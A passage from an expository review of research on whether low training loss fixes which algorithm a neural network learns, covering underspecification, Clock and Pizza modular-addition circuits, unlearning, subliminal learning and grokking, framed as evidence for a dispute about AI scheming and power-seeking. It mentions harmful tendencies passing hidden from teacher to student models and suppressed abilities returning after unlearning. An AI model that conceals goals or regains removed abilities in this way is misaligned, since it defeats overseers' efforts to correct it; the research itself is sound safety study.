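The ResNet-50s varied about 20 times as much on pixelated photographs as on normal ones, but only about twice as much on ObjectNet. A network's accuracy on ImageNet was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the distorted photographs. The copies of BiT, which were trained on more data, varied less than the ResNet-50s on pixelated photographs but more on those with altered contrast, so more training data did not clearly reduce the variation.

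Medical classifiers showed a similar pattern. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned ten copies of a network that detects eye disease in photographs of the retina. The copies differed more on photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test set.

Even on data of a familiar kind, networks with similar accuracy can make different mistakes. Im, Tao and Branson (2016), in *An empirical analysis of the optimization of deep network loss surfaces*, trained an image classifier with several variants of gradient descent, using the same starting weights and batches of examples each time. The networks had similar error rates but classified about 8 per cent of new photographs differently. The next table compares this result with those of the other experiments.

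| Networks | Test | Error rate | Average disagreement between two networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier (Im and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | about 11% | about 8% |
| BERT (McCoy and colleagues) | Ordinary sentence pairs | about 16% | 6.9% |
| ResNet-50 (D'Amour and colleagues) | ImageNet | 24.1% | 16.0% |
| ResNet-50 (D'Amour and colleagues) | ObjectNet | 74.1% | 50.9% |
| BiT (D'Amour and colleagues) | ImageNet | 13.8% | 6.4% |
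| BiT (D'Amour and colleagues) | ObjectNet | 48.0% | 25.3% |

The ResNet-50s' disagreement and error rates are both about three times as high on ObjectNet as on ImageNet. Networks that make more mistakes have more opportunities to disagree, so the increase in disagreement alone is weak evidence that unfamiliar data reveal deeper differences between networks. The results on pixelated photographs are better evidence, because some networks were clearly more accurate than others on those images.

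All these experiments compared accuracy rather than loss. Two networks can choose the same answers but have different losses, because loss also depends on how confident each network is in its answers.

### Equal loss close to the minimum

*Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2022) compares two networks with the same architecture and nearly the same loss. The researchers generated artificial text from a random grammar, so they could calculate the lowest possible loss, which was 3.196. They trained one network normally to fill in missing words. The second had an additional objective, intended to make it less useful for other tasks without raising its loss. The final losses were 3.204 and 3.206.

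The other tasks were to identify hidden grammatical categories in the sentences. Liu and colleagues froze each network and trained a linear classifier on its internal activity. On one task, the classifier was right 89.9 per cent of the time with the normal network and 83.1 per cent with the sabotaged one. They also considered a hypothetical network that looks up the correct probability of every missing word. It would have the lowest possible loss, but a classifier given those probabilities was right only 71.2 per cent of the time.

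The networks' outputs may still have been similar. Their excess losses were about 0.008 and 0.010, so by Pinsker's inequality their predictions were at most 0.13 apart on average. The networks differed in how useful their internal activity was for further training. Developers nearly always train a language model further after pretraining, so this difference could affect how the finished system behaves.

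Two other comparisons gave similar results. Larger networks did 2.0 to 6.9 percentage points better than smaller ones with almost the same loss, depending on the text. Networks also kept improving on the grammatical tasks after their loss had levelled off. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the randomness of SGD. Even a perfect language model has some loss on each batch, so the weights keep changing. Under simplifying assumptions, they proved that the weights drift through the region of minimal loss towards flatter places, where small changes to the weights affect the loss less. In their experiments, networks in flatter places did better on the other tasks.

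### Fifty pretraining runs

The result of fine-tuning on a small dataset might depend more on chance than the result of pretraining does. For *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained language models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Counting earlier runs, they had ten runs of each size, each trained on about 300 billion tokens. Runs of the same size differed in their starting weights and in how the training text was divided into batches.

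Accuracy on standard tests was generally consistent across runs of the same model size, except in two runs of the largest model, both of which had loss spikes. The grammatical and semantic information that researchers could read from the networks' internal activity also developed in much the same way in every run.

Agreement on individual questions was much lower. Van der Wal and colleagues measured it with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 if two models always choose the same answer and 0 if they agree as often as expected by chance. At the end of training, kappa was about 0.5. If the models chose each of four answers about equally often, they would agree on 25 per cent of questions by chance, and a kappa of 0.5 would mean they agreed on 62.5 per cent.

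Agreement had been higher early on, with a kappa of about 0.7 after 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps. Other researchers have found that language models first rely mainly on how common each word is, so the runs may have agreed more then because they had all learned the same word frequencies. The runs could still have had fairly similar probabilities at the end, despite their low agreement, because small models are unsure about many questions and a slight change in their probabilities can change which answer comes first.

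The loss hardly varies between successful runs. In 2026, Cai and colleagues repeated ordinary distillation from different starting weights, with the training text in the same order, and the final losses of two runs differed by only 0.001 nats. Two runs with losses this close can still answer thousands of questions differently.

### Loss as a predictor of ability

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from models of different sizes. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) pretrained more than 30 language models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They gave the models 12 tests, including trivia, reading comprehension, school and university exams, and mathematical word problems.

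Three of the models had 1.5 billion, 6 billion and 32 billion parameters and trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. Du and colleagues tested them after roughly every 43 billion tokens and plotted each score against the training loss. On every test, the scores of all three models fell on the same curve. The rank correlation between loss and score, which would be −1 if a lower loss always went with a higher score, ranged from −0.996 on a trivia test to −0.804 on an exam.

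Loss and scores both improve during training, so a strong correlation between them within one run is unsurprising. More impressively, a small model trained for a long time and a large model trained briefly had the same scores once they reached the same loss. Du and colleagues confirmed this with 28 models of 300 million to 6 billion parameters, each trained from scratch on between 33 billion and 500 billion tokens.

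Du and colleagues found much the same in published figures for Meta's LLaMA models. The one exception was the largest model early in its training, when it did worse than smaller models with the same loss. They suspect this was an artefact of how Meta smoothed the curves.

On four of the hardest tests, all three models scored no better than chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, then began to improve. On two of these tests, the researchers checked whether this pattern appeared only because answers were scored as either right or wrong. They found that the probability the models gave to the correct answer also began to rise at about the same loss. Loss therefore predicts ability only if someone has already measured how models perform at that loss. Someone who had seen only models with losses above 2.2 would not have known that scores were about to rise.

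Qin and colleagues reported a similar result in 2026 from experiments with scarce training text. They trained some models on each text once and others on many repetitions or paraphrases of the same text. When they plotted average accuracy on five tests against held-out loss, the models fell on a single curve regardless of size or training method. For tests that were too hard for such small models, they measured the probability the models gave the correct answer and again found a single curve. They concluded that held-out loss predicts ability regardless of how a model was trained.

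That conclusion is too broad for two ways of getting more training out of a limited supply of text. Lu and Liu's largest distilled students are a counterexample. They were worse than an ordinarily trained network at predicting text like their training data, but better on average at predicting other kinds. Based on their held-out loss, one would have expected them to be worse at both.

Du and colleagues make the more limited claim that models with equal loss get equal scores if they share training text, tokenizer and architecture. They add that if the training text contains nothing like a test question, a model's answer may depend on things other than loss, such as the model's size.

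Liu and colleagues found that larger models did better at the same loss, whereas Du and colleagues found no effect of size. Part of the reason may be that Liu and colleagues' models were very close to the lowest possible loss. Networks that reach that minimum all have the same loss, however else they differ. Du and colleagues trained on real text, where models are still well above the minimum, and further training lowers the loss and improves their abilities together.

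### Why average scores agree when behaviour differs

A test score is an average over many questions, so two networks can have the same score and still answer many questions differently. Suppose two networks each have a 75 per cent chance of getting any of 1,000 questions right, independently of each other. Their scores would typically differ by about 2 percentage points, but one would be right and the other wrong on about 375 questions. Real networks share more of their mistakes than this, but the fifty pretraining runs also had similar scores and different answers.

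Averaging hides these differences only if the mistakes are largely unrelated. Mistakes on the sentence pairs with swapped subjects and objects are related, because every pair tests whether the network uses word order. If it relies on shared words instead, it gets nearly all of these pairs wrong, and a longer test would not bring its score closer to that of a network that does better. On ordinary sentence pairs, this shortcut seldom gives the wrong answer.

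A given loss therefore constrains average performance on common tasks much more tightly than it constrains behaviour in situations that the training data rarely or never contain. For the dispute about scheming, this means loss is a good guide to a model's capability but a poor guide to what the model would do in a new kind of situation, such as a real chance to gain power.

Larger and more varied training sets should reduce this problem, because they leave out fewer situations. It is hard to know by how much for today's largest models, since few developers can afford to train such a model ten times and compare the copies.

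### Generalisation bounds

Turner cited PAC-Bayes limits on the error rate for new examples. The simplest theorem of this type depends on how briefly one can describe the network. Suppose a code chosen before training can describe the network in K bits, and the network learned from n independent examples. Then, with a probability of at least 95 per cent,

error rate on new examples ≤ error rate on training examples + √((K ln 2 + ln 20)/(2n))

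MNIST has 60,000 training images. A network with 100,000 weights of 32 bits each takes 3.2 million bits to describe, so the square root is 4.3. The theorem guarantees an error rate of at most 430 per cent, which is useless. If the network took only 1,000 bits to describe, the square root would be 0.076, and the error rate on new digits would be at most 7.6 percentage points above the error rate on the training digits.

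PAC-Bayes theory gets closer to the measured error by considering a network drawn at random from a distribution over similar weights. The formula then replaces the description length with the divergence between this distribution and one fixed before training. The divergence can be small if the network still works after small random changes to its weights, because the weights then don't have to be specified exactly. Researchers used this approach to reach the 2.7 per cent guarantee that Turner recalled.

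On 10,000 new digits, that guarantee allows 270 mistakes, while the network makes about 200. The guarantee doesn't restrict which digits the network gets wrong, so two networks could each make 200 mistakes on entirely different digits and disagree on 400.

Researchers have since proved bounds for language models, including some with billions of parameters. They usually compress the trained network until its description is short compared with the training text. These bounds are lower than the loss from random guessing but far above the measured loss. Like the MNIST bound, they apply only to new examples from the training distribution, so they would not have helped identify which of the 100 BERTs ignored word order.

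Even a perfectly tight bound would not identify which algorithm a network had learned. The simplest bound depends only on the length of the description, the number of examples and the training error, so it is the same for any two networks that match on all three. Researchers have also proved bounds by distilling a complicated network into a simpler one that makes nearly the same predictions. The simpler network has a much better bound, which under certain conditions carries over to the original. The proof requires the two networks to make similar predictions, but not to compute them in the same way.

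## Do networks that give the same outputs run the same algorithm?

To tell whether two networks run the same algorithm, researchers must be able to recover their internal steps. Nobody can do that completely for a large language model, so most of the evidence comes from small networks that have learned a simple mathematical task. These tasks have so few possible inputs that researchers can check a network's answer to every one.

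### The Clock

Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock, where three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock because the count starts again after 12. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to add this way with 59 numbers instead of 12, which gives 3,481 possible questions. Each network learned an embedding for every number, which is a list of values that represents the number inside the network. In many of the networks, the embeddings arranged the numbers in circles.

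An earlier team led by Neel Nanda had worked out how one such network adds. Zhong and colleagues call its method the Clock. If w is the angle between neighbouring numbers on the circle, it has three steps:

1. Place a and b on the circle, at the points (cos wa, sin wa) and (cos wb, sin wb).
2. Add the two angles. The network has only the coordinates to work with, so it multiplies them: cos w(a + b) = cos wa × cos wb − sin wa × sin wb, with a similar formula for the sine.
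3. Compare the result with the angle of every possible answer c. The logit for c is cos w(a + b − c), which is highest when c is the right answer.

On an ordinary clock, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. The angles add up to 390°, which is the same direction as 30°, the position of 1. The logit is 1 for the answer 1, 0.87 for 2 and −1 for 7.

The second step requires the network to multiply one input by another. A transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, can do this in its attention layers, which pass information between tokens in proportions that depend on the tokens.

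### The Pizza

Zhong and colleagues found a second method in networks whose attention they had fixed at a constant value. These networks cannot multiply in the attention layer. They start from the same circles but then do something else:

1. Place a and b on the circle, as in the Clock.
2. Take the midpoint between the two points. It lies at the angle w(a + b)/2 or directly opposite, at a distance of |cos w(a − b)/2| from the centre.
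3. Double the angle of the midpoint and compare the result with every possible answer. The logit for c is |cos w(a − b)/2| × cos w(a + b − c).

The midpoint of 10 and 3 is at 15°, about a quarter of the way from the centre to the rim. Doubling 15° gives 30°, so the answer is again 1. Some pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the opposite side, at 195°, and doubling that angle also gives 30°. The network can approximate the doubling with absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and two ReLU units can compute an absolute value. All pairs of numbers with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, and the area closest to that line looks like two opposite slices of pizza.

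Unlike the Clock, the Pizza produces small logits when the two numbers are almost opposite each other on the circle. On a clock face, for example, 10 and 4 are directly opposite, so their midpoint is the centre, which has no direction. With 59 numbers no two are exactly opposite, but for a pair 29 steps apart the logits shrink to 2.7 per cent of their full size. The networks compensate by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, so that a pair on opposite sides of one circle is closer together on another.

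### How to tell the two apart

Zhong and colleagues compared a network that used constant attention with one that used ordinary attention. Both learned to add correctly, but they differed on several measures.

| | Constant attention | Ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetry | 99.4% | 33.4% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with only three circles left | 91.4% | 100% |

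Gradient symmetry measures whether the same small change to either number's embedding has the same effect on the logits. It does in the Pizza, where the logits depend only on the midpoint of the two embeddings. In the Clock, the network multiplies the embeddings, so the effect of changing one depends on the other. Distance irrelevance is close to 0 if the logit for the right answer depends only on how far apart the two numbers are, as the Pizza's formula predicts, and higher if the distance makes little difference.

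The researchers also removed everything from the embeddings except a single circle. The network with constant attention then got every question wrong when the two numbers were certain distances apart, while the other network's accuracy did not depend on distance. With one circle left, the Pizza's formula explained about 99 per cent of the variation in the constant-attention network's logits, and the Clock's formula explained about 75 per cent.

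The Clock and the Pizza pick the same answers, but they are not strictly the same function, because the Pizza is less confident about numbers that are far apart. This difference has almost no effect on the loss when a network always gives nearly all the probability to the right answer.

### Which settings favour which method

A network that cannot multiply obviously won't learn the Clock in its usual form. The more interesting networks are the ones that could learn either. Zhong and colleagues mixed the two kinds of attention:

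attention used = α × learned attention + (1 − α) × constant attention

They trained many networks with values of α between 0 and 1. The networks learned the Pizza at low values and the Clock at high values, with a sharp change between them. In wider networks, this change came at a higher α. The researchers attribute this to extra width helping the layers of ordinary units more than it helps attention. Some networks near the boundary seem to have been hybrids, with some circles working like a Clock and others like a Pizza.

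These two methods don't cover everything the networks learned. Of the one-layer transformers that answered all the held-out questions correctly, 34 per cent had circular embeddings. Among networks with two to four layers, the share was 6 to 12 per cent. The rest arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left it to later researchers to find out how those networks add.

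All these networks learned the same task and reached perfect accuracy, but which method each one used depended on the strength of attention and the width of the network, both of which are part of the inductive bias. The method could not have been predicted from knowing only that the network would reach a very low loss.

### One family of algorithms, different members

Modular addition is an example of a group, a set of reversible operations that can be carried out one after another. The 120 ways to rearrange five objects form another. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained networks on seven groups. Given two operations, each network had to output the single operation with the same effect as both together.

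They concluded that all their networks used a generalised form of the Clock:

1. Turn a and b into matrices (square tables of numbers).
2. Multiply the two matrices, which gives the matrix of the combined operation.
3. For each possible answer c, multiply the result by the matrix that undoes c and add up the diagonal. This sum is highest when c is right.

For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the method is the Clock. But most groups have several basic sets of matrices, called irreducible representations, and a network can use any of them. For rearrangements of five objects, the simplest representation assigns 1 to a rearrangement that takes an even number of swaps and −1 to one that takes an odd number. Multiplying these numbers narrows the 120 possible answers to 60. Another representation uses 4 × 4 matrices and is enough on its own to identify the answer.

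Chughtai and colleagues trained 50 networks on this group, changing only the random seed. Most often, a network used two representations, typically the two just described, but some networks used more or different ones. No network used a 6 × 6 representation. The researchers call this weak universality, meaning that the networks share a general method but differ in which components they learn, how many, and in what order. Under strong universality, every run would have produced the same components.

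Two findings bear on the loss-minimising argument. First, one 4 × 4 representation performs better than the other for weights of the same total size, but the networks learned the worse one more often. Training penalised large weights, so perfectly minimising the loss plus the penalty should have produced the better one. Second, replacing the relevant activity in one network with the exact matrices reduced its loss by 70 per cent, from 0.0000024 to 0.0000007. The network had learned a slightly inaccurate version of the algorithm, although an exact version would have had a lower loss.

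Researchers disagree about whether Chughtai and colleagues identified the right algorithm. Dashiell Stander and colleagues examined networks trained on rearrangements under the same conditions and found that the networks used cosets, which are certain sets of rearrangements. One coset contains all the rearrangements that move the first object to third place. If b moves the first object to second place, and a moves whatever is in second place to third, then doing b and then a gives a rearrangement in this coset. A network that checks enough cosets can identify the answer without multiplying matrices.

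### Is it one algorithm after all?

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) argues that the apparently different solutions are versions of one abstract algorithm, modelled on the Chinese remainder theorem. For example, several numbers between 0 and 90 leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, and several leave a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, but only the number 10 does both.

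On their account, each circle in the network acts like one of these divisions. If the numbers run from 0 to 65, a unit can respond to exactly those numbers that leave a certain remainder when divided by 6. With 59 numbers this is impossible, because 59 is prime. Instead, a unit responds to numbers that lie close together on its circle, a set that McCracken and colleagues call an approximate coset. The right answer is the only number that lies near the right place on every circle, although many numbers do so on a single circle.

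They also proved that the number of circles needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of possible answers. By their formula, six randomly chosen circles are enough for 59 possible answers, in the sense that the logit of the right answer then has at least a 95 per cent chance of exceeding all the others by at least a tenth of its own value. This agrees fairly well with the three to eight circles that Nanda's team found in a network of the same kind.

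McCracken and colleagues tested the theory on transformers with both kinds of attention and on networks without attention, with up to four layers. Almost all units in the first layer responded to the sum of a simple wave in *a* and a simple wave in *b*. Replacing the units' inputs with idealised waves usually left the network's accuracy unchanged.

McCracken and colleagues compare their abstract algorithm to breadth-first search, a standard way to explore a network of connections. Programmers can store the list of places to visit in different ways, which makes the compiled programs very different, but they still call the algorithm breadth-first search. Similarly, McCracken and colleagues regard the Clock and the Pizza as two implementations of the same abstract algorithm.

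In a follow-up, *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), some of the same researchers claim that the Clock does not occur naturally at all. They examined the signals that reach the first layer of units after attention. If the attention layer had already added the angles, these signals would lie on a circle. Instead they filled a disc, as they would under the Pizza, even in a network that Zhong and colleagues had published as an example of the Clock.

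The researchers then trained 703 networks of each type and recorded which pair of numbers activated each unit most strongly. On this measure, the two kinds of transformer were almost the same, with a distance of 0.03 between them, compared with 0.29 for the most different pair of architectures in the study. But on Zhong and colleagues' measure of gradient symmetry, the distance was 0.78, compared with a maximum of 1.35, which Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues call a very strong difference. They also found that some units in the networks with ordinary attention respond directly to the sum of the two numbers, as the Clock predicts, and they describe attention as a weak source of multiplication.

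So the transformers with ordinary attention seem to do mostly what the others do, plus some multiplication. Whether this counts as one algorithm or two depends on how finely we distinguish algorithms. The coarsest definition treats all networks that add correctly as running the same algorithm, "add the numbers", which makes the third link in the loss-minimising argument true by definition. The link is always false under the finest definition, because any two networks with different weights then run different algorithms.

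Distinguishing between two algorithms is worthwhile if the difference has consequences. Column addition and counting, for example, differ in what happens when someone is interrupted, and the Clock and the Pizza differ in which answers go wrong when a researcher deletes all circles but one. In the dispute about scheming, the relevant difference is whether a network reasons about its own training, which could greatly affect what it does later. This difference is much coarser than the one between the Clock and the Pizza, so the networks that learn those two algorithms are a poor guide to how often training would fail to determine whether a network reasons about its training.

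### Many descriptions of one network

A good enough test for which algorithm a network runs might eventually settle the disagreement over modular addition. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) checked whether the usual tests give a unique answer. They trained tiny networks on logical functions such as XOR, which is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. One network had two hidden layers of three units, small enough for them to try nearly every possible explanation of how it worked.

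Méloux and colleagues used two methods. In the circuit-first method, they deleted parts of the network and kept each remainder, or circuit, that still computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to label every unit in the circuit as a logical operation, such as AND or OR, so that the labels matched the units' activity. In this one network, they found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 536 valid labellings each, or about 45,500 explanations in all.

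The algorithm-first method starts with a formula, for example "A or B, but not both A and B", and looks for units that could compute each step. To test a candidate unit, the researchers run the network on one input, copy that unit's activity into a run on another input, and check whether the output changes as the formula predicts. They tried two formulas on the same network. Both passed the test perfectly, with a combined total of 159 different assignments of steps to units.

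The number of explanations rose steeply with the size of the network. When Méloux and colleagues increased the width of the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number grew from 38 to 910,000 with the circuit-first method and from 8 to 3,700 with the other method. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four functions.

The researchers stopped training at different levels of loss, from 0.1 down to 0.000001, to test whether there are so many explanations because training ended before the networks had learned the function exactly.

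| | Circuit-first method | Algorithm-first method |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of 0.1 | Significantly fewer circuits and labellings | No significant difference reported |
| Loss between 0.1 and 0.00001 | No clear change | No clear change |
| Loss of 0.00001 or less | No clear change | Modest but significant fall in the number of algorithms |

With the algorithm-first method, a very low loss slightly narrowed the choice of algorithms, which is some evidence that loss constrains them. But the number of ways to assign an algorithm's steps to units did not fall, and the circuit-first method showed no narrowing at low losses. Méloux and colleagues even found several valid explanations for untrained networks that computed a logical function by chance.

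These counts are easy to misread because they count simplified descriptions of a network's computation. A network with fixed weights performs one definite series of multiplications and additions, but many simpler descriptions can fit that series, and some of them are closely related. In one XOR network, 4 of 56 possible formulas fitted. Two of those four assign the same pair of units to the same pair of steps and differ only in whether high activity in a unit means "yes" or "no". The researchers tried to exclude such trivial variants but evidently missed some.

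Even so, the result makes it harder to show that training selects one algorithm over another, because doing so requires a test that can distinguish the two inside a network. Even for functions as simple as XOR, several candidates often pass the existing tests. The complexity of real tasks might rule out more candidates, but larger networks also offer more places to find them. In a network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few small layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

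### Low loss with different features

Another way to compare networks is by the input features they rely on. Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, call two networks mechanistically similar if they are unaffected by the same kinds of change in the input. For example, replacing the meadow behind a cow with a beach affects a network that identifies cows by the meadow, but not one that identifies them by their shape.

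Researchers added a tiny box to each photograph in CIFAR-10, in a position that indicated its class. Image classifiers trained on these photographs relied on the box, and their accuracy fell substantially when the researchers moved the boxes at random. Classifiers trained on photographs without boxes had learned to recognise the objects, so moving the boxes did not affect their accuracy.

Lubana and colleagues then tested networks whose weights lay between those of a network that relies on the box and one that relies on the object. Networks on a straight line between the two performed badly, but the researchers easily found a gently curved path along which performance stayed good. Both kinds of network therefore belong to one connected region of low loss, and the loss does not mark a boundary between them.

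The researchers deliberately produced the two kinds of network by training them on different photographs. When either the box or the object was enough to give the answer, the networks reliably learned to use the box, which is easier to learn. Low loss was therefore compatible with using either one, and inductive bias predictably determined which one the networks used. The two networks also behave differently when someone moves the box, so they are an example of the second link failing as well as the third.

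Lubana and colleagues argue that two networks must rely on different features if there is a barrier of high loss on the straight line between their weights, even after reordering their units to match. Brief fine-tuning usually doesn't move a network across such a barrier. They infer that fine-tuning on clean data may fail to stop a network from relying on a misleading feature, and they confirm this in experiments.

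### What a student copies

Since distillation matches only outputs, it is a natural test of the third link. If outputs fixed the algorithm, a student that matched its teacher well would have to work in the same way. (Many students don't match their teachers closely to begin with, which limits what this test can establish.)

Haskins and Adams (2025) compared the internal workings of the language model GPT-2 with those of DistilGPT2, a student with half as many layers. The student behaved broadly like its teacher, but it had merged some of the teacher's components, dropped others, and depended more heavily on the few that remained. Haskins and Adams found similar changes in other pairs of models. This is modest evidence, because a student with fewer layers could hardly have copied every step. It does establish that a student can do much the same job with different internal computations, and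 that these may be more fragile, since damage to a single important component has a larger effect.

A stronger test comes from research on unlearning, which means training a model to stop using some knowledge or ability. Lee and colleagues (2025) began with an ideal case, in which they trained a model with an unwanted ability to match the outputs of another model that had never learned it. In one experiment, the first model had been trained on English and Korean and had to unlearn Korean. Afterwards the two models behaved almost alike, but the first model regained its Korean after a little further training on the language, much faster than the second model could learn it.

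Then they trained a student with random starting weights on the same outputs. It also behaved like the model without the ability, but it was about as slow to learn Korean as a model that had never been trained on it, so the suppressed ability had not transferred. Lee and colleagues got the same result when they first used an ordinary unlearning method on a model and then distilled that model into a randomly initialised network.

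These experiments separate behaviour from internals more cleanly than the arithmetic networks do. Two networks learned to produce the same outputs from the same teacher, but one still contained machinery for Korean that the other lacked, because they had started from different points. This difference was not visible in their ordinary outputs. The imitation was imperfect, so the outputs of the network that kept this machinery may have retained some trace of the ability, but Lee and colleagues could not have predicted from its loss how quickly it would recover Korean. The models were small by current standards.

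Starting weights have the opposite effect in subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025. They instructed a language model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They removed any list that did not fit a strict format, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on the rest. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal 12 per cent of the time before fine-tuning and more than 60 per cent of the time afterwards, although the fine-tuning data contained only numbers. Harmful tendencies passed from teacher to student in the same way.

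The effect usually disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models. It therefore can't be due to a hidden message about owls that any reader of the numbers could pick up. Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that explains why a shared starting point matters. Suppose that the teacher's weights differ from the student's by a small change d, and let g be the slope of the output with respect to the weights for some input. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about g·d (the two lists multiplied entry by entry and added up). If the student takes a gradient step of size s to reduce the squared error, its weights change by

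s × (g·d) × g

The component of this change along d is proportional to (g·d)², which can't be negative. So training the student to match the teacher's output on any input never moves it away from the teacher's weights, and usually moves it closer. If the student and teacher start from different weights, the gap between their outputs is no longer g·d and the argument fails.

The theorem covers only small changes to the weights, which may explain why Stanton and colleagues found that starting an image classifier from its teacher's initial weights did not make it match the teacher any better. Their teacher had moved far from those weights over hundreds of passes through the data, whereas the teacher with a preference for owls was still very close to the model its student started from.

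Training a student to match its teacher's outputs on a narrow set of inputs can make its whole internal state more like the teacher's, including parts unrelated to those inputs. But this effect also depends on the student's starting weights. Two students that learn equally well from the same numbers can end up with different traits if they started from different models.

### Evidence that networks converge

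Even if many algorithms could produce the same outputs, training may nearly always find the same one. There is good evidence that it often finds similar ones. Chughtai and colleagues cite work by Chris Olah and colleagues, who found curve-detecting units with similar connections in the early layers of many different image classifiers. Van der Wal and colleagues also found that the fifty language models they studied developed grammatical information in much the same way whatever their random seed.

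Tigges and colleagues (2024) followed the circuits for several simple language tasks in models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, over 300 billion tokens of training. The same kinds of component appeared after similar amounts of training in models of different sizes. The attention heads (the separate units of an attention layer) that did a job sometimes changed during training, but the overall algorithm stayed the same. These models, which were trained on real text, show something like the weak universality that Chughtai and colleagues found.

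Individual units are much less consistent. Gurnee and colleagues (2024) compared five GPT-2 models trained from different random seeds and found that only 1 to 5 per cent of units had a close counterpart in the other models. A network can spread the same information over its units in many ways, so the models may still run the same algorithm.

Huh and colleagues (2024) argued that as networks get larger and more capable, they converge on a shared way of representing the world. They tested whether two networks represent the same items as similar, for example whether both place a picture of a dog closer to one of a wolf than to one of a bus. More capable vision models matched each other more closely. Better language models also matched vision models more closely, even though the language models had learned from text and the vision models from pictures. But the match between language and vision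 models reached only about 0.16 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Similar representations also don't guarantee similar algorithms. The Clock and the Pizza, for example, are different algorithms that both begin with numbers on a circle.

Convergence would make it easier to predict what a network will learn, but low loss alone would still not show which algorithm it had learned. The networks in these studies had similar architectures and training data, or at least learned about the same world, which could explain why they were alike. Lee and colleagues' two imitators had the same targets but still differed internally because they had different histories. Predicting which algorithm a new network will have would require knowing what training tends to produce from a given starting point, and researchers have so far learned this by examining the insides of trained networks.

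## Does the moment training stops decide which algorithm is found?

A network can pass through several algorithms in a single training run, so the one it ends up with can depend on when training stops. A developer may be unable to tell from the training loss at that point which algorithm the network has learned.

### From memorised answers to a general rule

The best-known examples use the clock-like arithmetic of the previous section. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on half of all possible questions in division modulo 97 and tested it on the other half. The network got nearly all the training questions right within 1,000 steps. On the test questions, it did little better than guessing until about step 100,000 and needed almost a million steps to get nearly all of them right. They called this late improvement grokking.

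The held-out loss rose from about step 100 to step 100,000 before it fell. Stopping as soon as the loss began to rise would have ended the run after a few hundred steps, before the network learned to divide.

The wait is longer with less training data. When networks trained on 25 to 30 per cent of the questions about combining rearrangements of five objects, removing 1 per cent of the training data lengthened the wait by 40 to 50 per cent. For a more complicated formula, networks trained on as much as 95 per cent of the questions had still only memorised them when the runs ended.

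In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) followed what happens inside a network during the wait before it generalises. They trained a network to add modulo 113 on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. The finished network used the Clock with five circles, so they could go back to any point in training, delete the part of the output that came from those circles, and recalculate the training loss. The loss would rise only a little if the network relied on memorised answers at that point, but a lot if it relied on the Clock.

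| Passes through the training pairs | What changes inside | Training loss | Held-out loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | The network memorises the pairs | Falls to near zero | High |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | The Clock forms alongside the memorised answers | Flat | Flat and high |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | The memorised answers disappear | Near zero | Falls suddenly |

Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, the training loss measured with the five circles removed rose steadily, while the ordinary training loss stayed flat. The network's method was changing, even though it fitted the training data equally well throughout. Training stopped after 1,400 passes would produce a memorised table rather than the network that can add found after 14,000, with almost the same training loss.

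### Why the network switches

Once a network gives the right answer to every training question, it can lower its loss only by becoming more confident, which usually takes larger weights. Weight decay pulls the other way. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, write the quantity that training reduces as

cross-entropy loss + (α/2) × (sum of the squared weights)

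where α is the strength of the weight decay. They call a circuit efficient if it produces large logits from small weights.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a memorising circuit and the Clock each raise the right answer's logit 15 above those of the 112 wrong ones. Both then have a cross-entropy loss of about 0.00003 nats. If the squared weights add up to 3,000 for the memorising circuit and 1,000 for the Clock, and α is 0.00001, the penalties are 0.015 and 0.005. The difference is about 300 times the cross-entropy loss, so gradient descent can still lower the total of loss and penalty by strengthening the Clock and weakening the memorising circuit. It does this late because the general circuit takes longer to learn, though Varma and colleagues don't know why.

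Their theory also predicts that memorising is more efficient than learning a general rule below some critical number of examples, because memorising needs larger weights with each extra example and a general rule does not. To test this, Varma and colleagues took networks that could add perfectly and continued training them on a small subset of the pairs. When the subset was small enough, accuracy on the other pairs fell to nearly zero, which they called ungrokking. As predicted, the strength of the weight decay did not affect the subset size at which this happened.

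They also trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs, slightly above their estimate of the critical number. At least six finished with intermediate accuracy on new pairs, 83 per cent in one case. Many others stayed at intermediate accuracy for millions of passes before they learned to add perfectly.

Weight decay can't be the whole explanation, because Power and colleagues' million-step run had none. Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent itself also tends towards efficient circuits. Nanda and colleagues, however, saw no grokking in their own networks without regularisation.

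Grokking is thus strong evidence that training loss alone does not predict which algorithm a network learns. It is weaker evidence against predicting the algorithm from the sum of the loss and the weight penalty, because long training in these experiments tended to find the algorithm with the lower sum.

### From reading the prompt to remembering the answer

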